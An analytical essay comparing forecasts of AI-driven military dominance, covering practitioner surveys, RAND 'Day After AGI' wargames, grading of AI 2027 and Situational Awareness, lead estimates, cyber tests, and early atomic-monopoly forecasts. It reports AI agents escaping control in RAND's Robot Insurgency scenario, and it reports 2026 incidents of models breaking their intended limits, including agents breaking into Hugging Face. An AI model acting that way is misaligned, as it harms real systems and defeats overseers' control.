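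Some surveys have asked closely related questions. Of the 111 practitioners, 42 answered a set of questions about nuclear weapons. Of those 42, 76 percent expected AI to affect deterrence or strategic stability, and 12 percent expected no significant change. But AI could affect deterrence by finding a state's submarines, which would weaken its ability to retaliate, or by giving it better warning of an attack, which would strengthen that ability. The result therefore doesn't support either Aschenbrenner or Fearon.

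When the same 42 people ranked the nuclear risks of AI, they worried most about mistakes. Sixty-two percent put erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three, and the same share included operators trusting a machine too readily under time pressure. In their written answers, they most feared accidental nuclear use. Some worried that a weaker state might build an automatic "dead hand" to launch its weapons, and that the system might malfunction. Goldstein and Salib share that worry, which suggests that at least a few respondents had vulnerable arsenals in mind.

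Of the 111 practitioners, 54 percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 percent expected it to lower the risk. Another 12 percent chose "other", generally explaining that the effect would depend on several things, including which country held the advantage. One respondent thought that the military that learned fastest would outperform the others "even if the AI itself is slightly worse", which is close to Mitre's point about adoption. Another suggested that the decisive competition might be over whose models other countries' governments and militaries come to depend on. Both imagined a contest that continues long after someone reaches AGI, but they were only two of the 111 respondents.

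Other projects covered specific technologies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* reports professional forecasters' estimates of whether the United States or China will put a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028. For *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability*, thirty experts forecast the progress of twelve technologies in the United States, Russia and China until 2040 and scored their possible impact. A neural network in a command system could help a country retaliate or cause it to act on a false alarm, but its adoption would not show whether a rival could disarm that country.

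The available surveys therefore help estimate only one of the four steps, the arrival of AGI, but their answers still affect the overall probability of dominance. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. If each of the three later steps is 70 percent likely, the chance that AGI arrives by then and goes on to produce dominance is about 7 percent. Even if each later step is 95 percent likely, the chance is only 17 percent. For someone who is certain of AGI by 2039, the same assumptions give 34 and 86 percent. Most of the practitioners named a year before 2039 as their best guess, so their estimates would probably fall between these two cases.

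A better survey would ask about disarmament directly. It could tell respondents to suppose that one country has had AGI for two years and no rival has it, then ask for the probability that this country could limit Russian retaliation to five warheads, and the probability that it could prevent retaliation entirely. If RAND's researchers and AI forecasters gave similar answers, much of their disagreement would be about dates and wording. It would be about what AI can do if RAND's researchers said 5 percent and the forecasters said 80.

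### Playing the president's advisers

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises begin with a crisis already under way. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions in about a year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in total. He describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", so the sessions should not be judged as forecasts.

In the crisis exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing a role, usually as members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. The players work out what the crisis means for American security, discuss options prepared by their imaginary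 staffs, and agree on advice for the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process.

RAND analysts watch and later review the notes for the judgments the players' advice depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans they wished someone had already written. RAND wrote both turns in advance, and nobody in the sessions that Smith and colleagues describe plays China. If a player thinks a threat would make Beijing back down, no opponent can show otherwise. The sessions can therefore show what experienced people would consider and want to know, but not whether their advice would work.

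Six groups played a scenario called Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith describe in *Infinite Potential* (2025), a companion report with the same main title. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for support.

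The players disagreed about what would go wrong for the United States if China reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gives its owner a lasting first-mover advantage, which is nearly the same question that divides Aschenbrenner from the skeptics.

The players' own answers affected what they recommended. Those who thought AGI conferred a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have cut short normal government procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that might help American AI companies but make relations with China less stable in a crisis. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American work, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

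The players' advice also depended on what each of them meant by "AGI", because that affected how much time they thought they had. Loose definitions, which produce earlier dates in surveys, could lead the White House to make a hasty decision.

These results don't show that the first-mover advantage is real. The players responded to a company's claim about a threshold, and no AI had to find a submarine or get past anyone's defenses. Belief in an ordinary first-mover advantage was enough for them to favor risky measures, even without the prospect of anything as large as nuclear disarmament. If they were wrong about that advantage, the United States would have risked a confrontation for very little.

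The belief also may not have caused the advice. People who already favored confronting China may have been quicker to accept that AGI would be decisive. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that intelligence agencies expect a lasting advantage, and the other half that the agencies expect rivals to catch up within months. If the groups were otherwise similar and their advice differed, the belief would be the likely reason. Smith and colleagues plan something similar for another scenario, in which later groups may receive capabilities that earlier ones lacked.

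### When the enemy is the AI

Four groups played that other scenario, Robot Insurgency, over two months starting in spring 2025. The 50 players were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one session all 11 players were current or former officials, and in another nine of the 12 were junior analysts, so the groups don't all represent a real cabinet equally well.

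The scenario opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories.

In the first turn, the players' response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They saw that the United States could not mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, and they asked for better ways to trace an attack quickly.

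After the second turn, all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any such emergency. They still worried that China or another state might take advantage of the crisis and asked for ways to deter that.

The Robot Insurgency scenario challenges the claim that the first state to develop AGI will dominate, because a state must control its AI to benefit from it. The "use" step assumes that leaders decide what the system does, while in this scenario they have lost that control. RAND chose the scenario because the danger would be large if it happened, so it gives no probability that AI will escape. Incidents on a far smaller scale have occurred since. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several from July and August 2026 in which AI models broke through their intended limits and acted against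 real systems.

RAND's series also includes a scenario called Cyber Surprise, which Girven listed among those the team still planned to report on.

### The view from Ottawa

*AI National Security Scenarios* is the Centre for International Governance Innovation's account of a one-day workshop it hosted with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in Ottawa on March 26, 2025. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Canada is not a contender for superintelligence, so its officials have to think about what happens when someone else wins, while American players ask how the United States can avoid losing.

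Participants received a background paper in advance describing several possible futures for 2030, which differed in how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. In one future, called "Hyperpower", a single actor has the only superintelligence and can control it. This is close to what Aschenbrenner wants for the United States. The organizers listed "global tyranny" as its main danger and, in response, proposed international cooperation to ensure that superintelligence serves humanity.

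The workshop also makes similar recommendations, including checks to stop a company's chief executive, a political leader or a single country from taking control of such a system for its own advantage. It also recommends preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the global risk tolerable. In another future, "Hypercompetition", two or more actors have superintelligence and the main danger is war at machine speed. For that case, the workshop recommends arms control and possibly agreed rules for sabotage and retaliation, an idea taken from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

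The workshop's organizers picked futures that would bring out neglected risks and asked readers to set aside which were most probable, so the inclusion of Hyperpower isn't evidence that it is likely. Nor is the participants' discussion of dominance their own forecast of it, because the background paper supplied the futures. The workshop does show another reaction to the same belief. Players in Two Moonshots who expected a first-mover advantage were inclined to race for it, whereas in Ottawa the prospect of one actor with sole control of superintelligence was a reason to build limits that would bind even the winner.

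## How the forecasts have held up

By October 2026, events have tested some of the beliefs recorded in surveys and exercises, but only those about when powerful AI will arrive and, in part, how far ahead the leading developers are. Anyone can compare dated forecasts of powerful AI with what has happened so far, and researchers have estimated the size of the lead. Nobody has tried to disarm a nuclear power with AI, and no president has had to decide whether to trust an AI system to do it.

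### AI 2027 against the calendar

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors included many numbers in *AI 2027* partly so that they could check it later. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, one of those co-authors, published the first grades in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, AI would take over coding in December 2027, after 32 months instead of 21, and become superintelligent in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before, which moves their estimates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

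The 65 percent is an average of very different results. In the scenario, AI's top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, a little above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

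The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 104 percent of the pace in the forecasters' model, but only 66 percent of the pace in their published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error. A strict grader would use the graph, since that is what people read at the time.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own predictions, averaged the scores by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the predictions individually would have given them a better overall score, 75 percent.

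In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, and Kokotajlo uses 75 percent. Some of the increase may be because the graders dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had gone badly. The forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the scenario's takeoff, scored low in both rounds. One of the scenario's authors wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the low score mostly reflected "a change in mind about the absolute value of uplift, rather than the rate", meaning they now think AI was helping less at the start than they had assumed.

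In the scenario, China also consolidates its AI companies and makes computing power a national priority by mid-2026. The forecasters say this "China Wakes Up" episode has not happened, though they note that they aren't China experts. They also doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic are as secure as the scenario's leading company, since neither is yet secure against current AI agents.

Events have moved at 75 percent of the pace in the forecast, which is a good result for one this detailed. But nearly all the predictions graded so far cover the period before AI takes over its own development. Those that bear on military dominance concern later events and have not yet been graded.

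Kokotajlo also made forecasts in 2021, in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but he lists misses too. Two events happened earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. Kokotajlo was also too pessimistic about AI propaganda, which did not spread as he expected.

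### Dates that moved later, then earlier

*AI 2027* places its events earlier than its co-author Eli Lifland expected. He told the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the December 2028 date that the team's model produced, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

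The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later over 2025. By February 2026 Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029, and Lifland in the early 2030s. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

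Forecasters should change their minds when new evidence comes in, and this group deserves credit for publishing each change. But a median forecast that moves by well over a year in three months is a poor basis for an irreversible decision, such as attacking a rival's data centers before a deadline.

The simplest of the group's methods shows why the date moves so easily. It starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If uplift minus one doubles every *D* months, the time until uplift rises from *U* to some target *T* is

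*D* × log₂((*T* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Reaching the target would then take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months from August 2026, which is spring 2028. But he regards 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on today's uplift, because METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study. Starting from 1.04, the same formula gives about 44 months, or spring 2030. The forecast therefore shifts by two years depending on how much AI helps programmers today, which people can in principle measure but have mostly estimated by asking programmers.

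The AI Futures Project's other two methods, based on company revenue and on the length of coding tasks, give similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat reassuring. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

The August update also states that the dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, but their supplementary material had implied the opposite. The condition is reasonable for a technical forecast, but it makes the forecast harder to refute, which is a criticism people usually make of think tanks. If governments or companies slow development and automated coders don't arrive until 2031, the forecasters can say the condition wasn't met.

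Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, have moved less this year. In February its forecasters gave even odds of AGI by 2033, and by late July the median for the site's question on the first general AI system was October 2032. That is five years after the date Aschenbrenner found plausible, but much closer to that date than to 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast.

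Other well-known AI figures have been wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* collects public forecasts that came due at the end of 2025. Elon Musk had said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" by then, which the reviewer judged mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, and none did. A single miss at 60 percent doesn't show bad judgment, because four in ten such forecasts should fail. Musk's "probably" is harder to assess because he gave no number.

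### What the benchmarks measure

To show how fast AI is progressing, people on the AI side most often cite METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that an AI completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, before a correction in March cut recent models' figures by up to 20 percent. By May, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

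Several later estimates put the horizon's doubling time at about four months, compared with about seven months over 2019 to 2025. At the faster rate, the horizon grows about eightfold in a year instead of about 3.3-fold.

AI progress has surprised even professional forecasters. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, published her predictions for 2026 on January 14. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she wrote that by early March her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reviewed ten of her other forecasts. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. She had thought this forecast had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous on a closer look.

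The time horizon has limits that matter for a military forecast. METR says that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so the measure stopped being reliable at about the point that matters most to the dispute. The AI Futures Project, which built its original model on time horizons, calls the method's weaknesses "huge". It isn't clear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and experts disagree strongly about whether the trend should speed up.

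The figure also depends on how often the AI must succeed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a 50 percent time horizon of years or even decades at the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and don't need many new ideas. At 90 percent reliability, the forecast is more like hours or days. An AI that succeeds half the time is very useful to a programmer, who can run the tests and try again. A disarming strike is almost the opposite of such a task, because its result can't be checked beforehand and a second attempt would come after the retaliation.

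Neither cautious nor confident forecasters have been consistently more accurate about benchmarks. In the year-end survey for 2025, respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and the actual score was 81, but they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. Since forecasters overestimated benchmark scores that year, the people with earlier timelines were less accurate on them.

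In 2026 the error has gone the other way. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is evidence against the view that AI is developing slowly, but not against RAND in particular, because the panel is mixed and RAND's writers on AGI, as far as their documents show, have not been predicting benchmark scores.

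A bad benchmark forecast also does not imply a bad AGI forecast. Epoch points out that someone can expect AGI late and still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of the abilities that matter.

### Aschenbrenner after two years

*Situational Awareness* makes enough claims tied to specific dates that at least two people have graded it with help from Anthropic's Claude. *How did Leopold do?* graded it in March 2026, and *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* did so in June. Claude did the substantive analysis for the March review and much of the research and drafting for the scorecard, so both are closer to a careful reader's notes than to an expert audit. The scorecard's grades are below.

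| Aschenbrenner's prediction | Grade in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates across knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms each add about a factor of three a year | On track |
| Investment grows toward trillion-dollar scale | On track, and ahead of his projections |
| Open-source models fade and secret algorithms protect the American lead | Wrong |
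| AI can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027–28 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Pending |
| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Pending |

His forecasts have been most accurate on the inputs to AI, such as money and computing power. He was too optimistic about revenue, which he thought would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. The March review put the best figure at $60 billion. Revenue has grown quickly since then, and a source told Reuters that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, but no single company reached his figure on time. The March review also found that the government's response was behind what he had predicted.

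Leopold Aschenbrenner's most famous prediction may never be clearly judged right or wrong. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would do an AI researcher's work by 2027. If it happens in 2029, critics will say he was wrong, and he could answer that something can be plausible and not happen. That defense would make "strikingly plausible" no bolder than Mitre's "might", although almost everyone has read it as a forecast.

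The prediction that turned out wrong is the most important one for the argument about dominance. Aschenbrenner thought the West's lead in algorithms might be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, unless China stole the algorithms. Chinese companies have instead developed some important techniques themselves and given away models that trail the best American ones by a few months. According to the scorecard, concentrating computing power gives less geopolitical advantage than he assumed if intelligence is cheap and widely available.

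Some commenters on the scorecard thought "wrong" was too harsh, since the very best models are still proprietary and investors evidently believe they will stay valuable. The scorecard's author concedes that the margin isn't huge and says that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the grade. More forecasters and graders should state in advance what would change their judgments.

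The March review found that competition between the United States and China had intensified, as Aschenbrenner predicted. Commenters questioned whether there was an arms race, replying that they saw little sign of a Chinese government push for AGI and that Beijing had even discouraged purchases of American chips. The AI Futures Project's assessment of "China Wakes Up" supports the commenters, at least up to August.

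### How long leads last

The second step in the chain requires one state to get far ahead and stay there. There are now several estimates of how far ahead anyone is. Two of the rows below mention open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Leader and follower | Estimated lead | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Best American company over its American rivals | 0–2 months | AI Futures Project, February 2026 |
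| Best American models over the best Chinese ones | About 7 months | AI Futures Project, August 2026 |
| Proprietary models over leading open-weight ones | 3–6 months | *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, June 2026 |
| Frontier models over two leading open-weight ones, in cyber tasks | 4–7 months | UK AI Security Institute, 2026 |

*AI 2027* put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, but the actual race has been closer. It put China about six months behind, which was about right. The closer race among American companies doesn't reduce America's lead over China, but it makes it less likely that one company could dictate terms to its own government, as happens in one of the scenario's endings.

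None of these leads is close to the "year or two or three" that Aschenbrenner thought would be decisive, though he also thought months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. A seven-month lead would be worth 20 years of ordinary military research only if AI made that research about 34 times faster. Nobody has shown a speedup close to that, but the present figures can't refute his claim because it is about what happens after an intelligence explosion starts.

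The gap in ability can also grow while the lead in months stays constant. If China stays seven months behind while AI progress accelerates, those seven months will contain more improvement than they do now. This is the strongest argument against reading the table as evidence that leads no longer matter.

Another weakness of the estimates is that they compare only models outsiders can test. A company may have a better model it hasn't released, and a government wouldn't publish a benchmark score for its best weapon. The estimates also don't measure adoption. If Mitre is right that using a technology well matters more than having it first, a military with the better model could still be behind.

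### RAND's forecast for 2040

The best-known forecast about AI and nuclear weapons that a defense research organization has attached a date to predates the current debate over military dominance through AGI. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reported on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 with nuclear specialists and AI researchers. The participants agreed that AI had "significant potential" to upset the foundations of nuclear stability by 2040.

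The announcement of Geist and Lohn's paper, headlined *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), was bolder than the paper itself. In the paper, they discuss ways AI could make nuclear war less likely as well as more likely. For instance, more reliable warning systems might prevent a false alarm, and better intelligence might reassure a nervous government. They end by saying that they cannot predict "which—if any" of their scenarios will happen.

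Geist and Lohn claimed only that AI could upset nuclear deterrence by 2040, so their claim won't be refuted if deterrence looks much the same then as it does today. To show that they were wrong, a critic would have to prove that AI never had any chance of upsetting deterrence, which is far harder than checking whether it did.

The prediction could also come true very easily, because Geist and Lohn hold that AI can be destabilizing even if it doesn't work. A system for tracking a rival's missile launchers can be destabilizing just by making the rival nervous. They wrote in the same paper that Russia and China already appeared to believe the United States was trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces. By that standard, the prediction had partly come true before it was published, so RAND deserves no credit for foresight if it proves correct.

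The abstract, which OODA Loop quotes, is easier to challenge. It says that AI could make nuclear stability worse by 2040 "even with only modest rates of technical progress". Progress since 2018 has been much faster than that. If modest progress is enough, the damage should be visible well before 2040, and each year without it should make us slightly more doubtful of the claim.

Some of the paper's less prominent claims could prove false. Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside because it would make the world "unrecognizable" and because most AI experts did not consider it imminent or inevitable. They concentrated on futures in which AI improves a great deal but remains fallible and worse than people at some things. If Kokotajlo or Lifland is even roughly right about timing, that assumption will fail in the 2030s. If AI is still worse than people in important ways in 2040, the AI forecasters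 will have misjudged the period. AI's abilities by then will be a much better test of the two groups than any claim about what "could" happen.

They also thought it "does not seem unreasonable" that by 2040 an AI could play parts of military wargames at a superhuman level. This is close to a prediction, but the double negative makes it too weak to test well. If it comes true ten years early, they will have correctly foreseen the advance but expected it too late, as Kokotajlo did with Diplomacy.

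The paper's technical work has aged well because it doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. RAND had modeled an attack on mobile missile launchers and found that knowing a launcher's exact location isn't enough to destroy it, since it can move while the weapon is in the air. A launcher driving at 30 kilometers an hour covers five kilometers in a ten-minute missile flight. The attacker would need three of the larger American submarine warheads, or five of the smaller ones, to cover a single launcher. One or two accurate cruise missiles fired from close by could do the same. Better AI would help find the launcher, but getting the weapons that close depends on bases and ships, which the other side can see and might limit by treaty.

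One forecast from the workshops has already held up well. Several AI researchers argued that computing hardware might become the limiting factor in AI, and that the small number of factories making advanced chips might make some form of control possible. Many other participants were skeptical. Five years later, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The researchers were right that chips could be a means of control, but the restrictions haven't stopped Chinese AI development, so the skeptics may still be right about how much such control can achieve.

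The 2017 workshops also complicate the idea that defense experts are cautious about AI's military potential and AI experts are not. When participants discussed whether AI could find and target a rival's retaliatory forces, a group made up mostly of nuclear-security experts concluded that it could. A group that included a prominent AI researcher disagreed, arguing that machine-learning systems are so easy to fool that states could hide their launchers from them.

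### A partial test in cyberspace

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon was a "splendid first cyber strike", and cyberattack is the one military use of AI for which there is substantial new evidence. That evidence can't confirm or refute Mitre's claim, since he only said "might", but it bears on his example's assumptions that a decisive capability could appear suddenly and that its owner would have it alone for long enough to use it.

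AI's cyber capability has risen quickly. In April and May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on attacks against simulated networks. Performance on the institute's cyber tasks this year has been above the trend since 2024. Outside these tests, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that disclosures of software flaws had spiked after Claude Mythos, a sign that AI was finding them in large numbers.

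OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. On September 1 it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at "Critical", the next level up in its safety framework. OpenAI set these thresholds and judged its own model against them, so the label is not an independent measurement. Companies also have mixed motives, because warning that a product is dangerous also advertises its capabilities. Even so, moving up a level in seven months is fast by military standards.

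This gives some support to the idea of sudden capability, but it is only a small problem for Mazarr's picture of a thousand small steps, because general ability has not jumped in the same way. Epoch's overall capabilities index has grown fairly steadily, by about 15 points a year according to the AI Futures Project. The change in cyberspace looks most like the "spiky" progress that Pruet and his colleagues at OpenAI described.

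By contrast, the evidence suggests that exclusive possession is unlikely to last. The institute tested models from two rival companies within about a month of each other. It also estimates that two leading open-weight models lag by four to seven months, so abilities confined to one or two American companies in spring could be available to anyone by winter. If the same lag holds for Astra, open-weight models should match its cyber abilities between January and April 2027, but the estimate comes from earlier models and may not apply to Astra.

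A four-month lead might still be enough for a government to do great damage if it had prepared its targets beforehand, since a cyberattack can take hours. But a lead of this length can't easily support lasting dominance unless the attacker uses it to stop its rivals from ever catching up.

The disclosures Epoch counted also help defenders, because a software owner who learns of a flaw can fix it and so block every attacker from using it. The advantage goes to whoever acts faster, and OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers partly in the hope that defenders would act first. Militaries can't safely count on this, since many of them run old software that is slow and expensive to repair.

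A laboratory's test network also differs greatly from a nuclear command system. Its designers include a route through it, because otherwise the test would measure nothing. The AI may try repeatedly, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. If a hypothetical attack works 30 percent of the time, ten independent attempts have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. This helps criminals, who can keep trying, but an attacker trying to stop a nuclear launch gets one attempt. That attempt has to work against a network that nobody outside the target country has seen in full, parts of which aren't connected to anything else.

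The tests also count reaching a goal somewhere in the network as success, whereas a disarming attack would have to block every path by which a launch order could travel, and keep them all blocked until the missiles are destroyed. Blocking those paths would not affect British submarine captains, who already have written instructions in a sealed letter on board.

OpenAI's agents showed that AI can attack real organizations when they broke into Hugging Face in July. No state gained anything from the attack, and it embarrassed the country furthest ahead in AI. Any lesson for military planners is at least as much about controlling their own systems as about the weakness of anyone else's.

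### Why a vague forecast survives

Nothing so far shows that either group is right about disarmament. Aschenbrenner's prediction depends on superintelligence, which does not exist, and Pimpale's is for the mid-2030s. Fearon says that AGI will not end nuclear vulnerability. That vulnerability remains, but the claim is untested because AGI has not yet been built.

The AI-community forecasters have taken more risks than the think tanks. Lifland said on AXRP that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but a specific one is more useful, even when the particular future it describes is unlikely. *AI 2027* has visible mistakes because it gave a number for SWE-bench and a lead in months. Mitre has no visible mistakes, but that is weak evidence that caution has worked better.

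The standard way of scoring probabilities shows what is wrong with that conclusion. The Brier score is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose that no decisive wonder weapon has appeared by 2035. If Mitre's "might" meant 5 percent, he scores 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. If it meant 50 percent, as CIA analysts most often read "may", he scores 0.25, the same as someone who answers every question by tossing a coin. And if the weapon does appear, the 5 percent forecaster scores 0.90, which is terrible. Because Mitre never gave a number, his admirers can choose the flattering one afterwards, whatever happens.

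An unblemished record of saying "might" and "could" doesn't distinguish an excellent forecaster from someone who had no idea, because both would have one. Mitre was trying to get senators to prepare for something that might happen, and hedged wording suited that purpose, so this isn't an accusation of bad faith.

The bold forecasters' successes don't add much support to their military claims either. Aschenbrenner was right about investment, which is a reason to listen to him on that subject, but it is very little evidence about whether a drone can find a submarine. That depends more on seawater and sonar than on the price of chips. Kokotajlo's record on the pace of AI is better evidence about when AGI will arrive than anything RAND has published, but he too has been wrong about how large the leads would be.

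Some parts of the later steps could be scored without a war. A navy could publish, or at least record in secret, the probability that a new sensor network will find its own submarines during an exercise, and then hold the exercise. If Pimpale's tenfold fall in the cost of interceptors happens, it will be visible in contract prices. RAND could replace "might" with a probability and a year, and Aschenbrenner could say what he would expect to see by 2030 if he were wrong about nuclear deterrents.

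## An earlier case: forecasts about the American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Historians can check some early forecasts about the atomic bomb against what happened, which nobody can yet do for forecasts of what a lead in AI would be worth. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. American scientists and officials tried to estimate how long this monopoly would last and what their country could do with it.

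### When Moscow would have a bomb

The earliest estimate was one of the best. In the fall of 1944, Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for President Roosevelt, and his colleague James Conant judged that the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. The following June, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, estimated that other nations might need three or four years after the weapon's first demonstration to overcome the American head start. The Soviet test came on August 29, 1949, four years and 23 days after Hiroshima and just outside that range.

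General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb. They needed four, so knowing the technology well was evidently not enough to forecast accurately. *The Manhattan Project*, a short official history, recounts that the Interim Committee, a group of top officials advising on atomic policy, talked to industrialists and concluded that the United States was three to ten years ahead in the plants needed to make bombs. That range includes the correct figure, but a government would plan very differently for three years than for ten.

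| Forecaster | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb | Compared with August 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, fall 1944 | In three or four years | One to two years too early |
| Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | Three or four years after the first demonstration | Within a month, at the late end |
| General Groves, 1945 | In twenty years | About 16 years too late |
| CIA, October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | At least four months too late |
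| CIA, July 1948 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 the earliest | Nearly four years too late, or ten months |
| Joint intelligence committee, July 1949 | The same | The same |

Steury (2005) remarks in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the CIA's forecasts became more precise and less accurate as the first Soviet test approached. In December 1947 the agency's analysts were "almost certain" that the Soviets could not produce a bomb before 1951. In July 1948 the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which the CIA's director sent to President Truman, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The analysts repeated the mid-1953 date five days before the test. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the subject, found that they did so again on September 20, 1949, three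 weeks after the test.

The analysts' main mistake concerned uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and the analysts trusted the surveys over their own spies. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and each month's shipment was enough to make up to 60 tons of it. The analysts reasoned that the Soviets didn't have the ore for a program of that size, so the program must be going badly.

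Franck and his colleagues had already seen the flaw in this reasoning in 1945, without spies in Germany. They wrote that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, very probably had large uranium deposits, and that the United States should not base its security on the hope that it didn't. They added that Russian physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power by 1940. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Stuart Symington, the secretary of the Air Force, wrote in late 1949 that Soviet technical capacity was greater than "our most pessimistic experts had previously believed". But in 1944 Bush and Conant had been more pessimistic than events justified.

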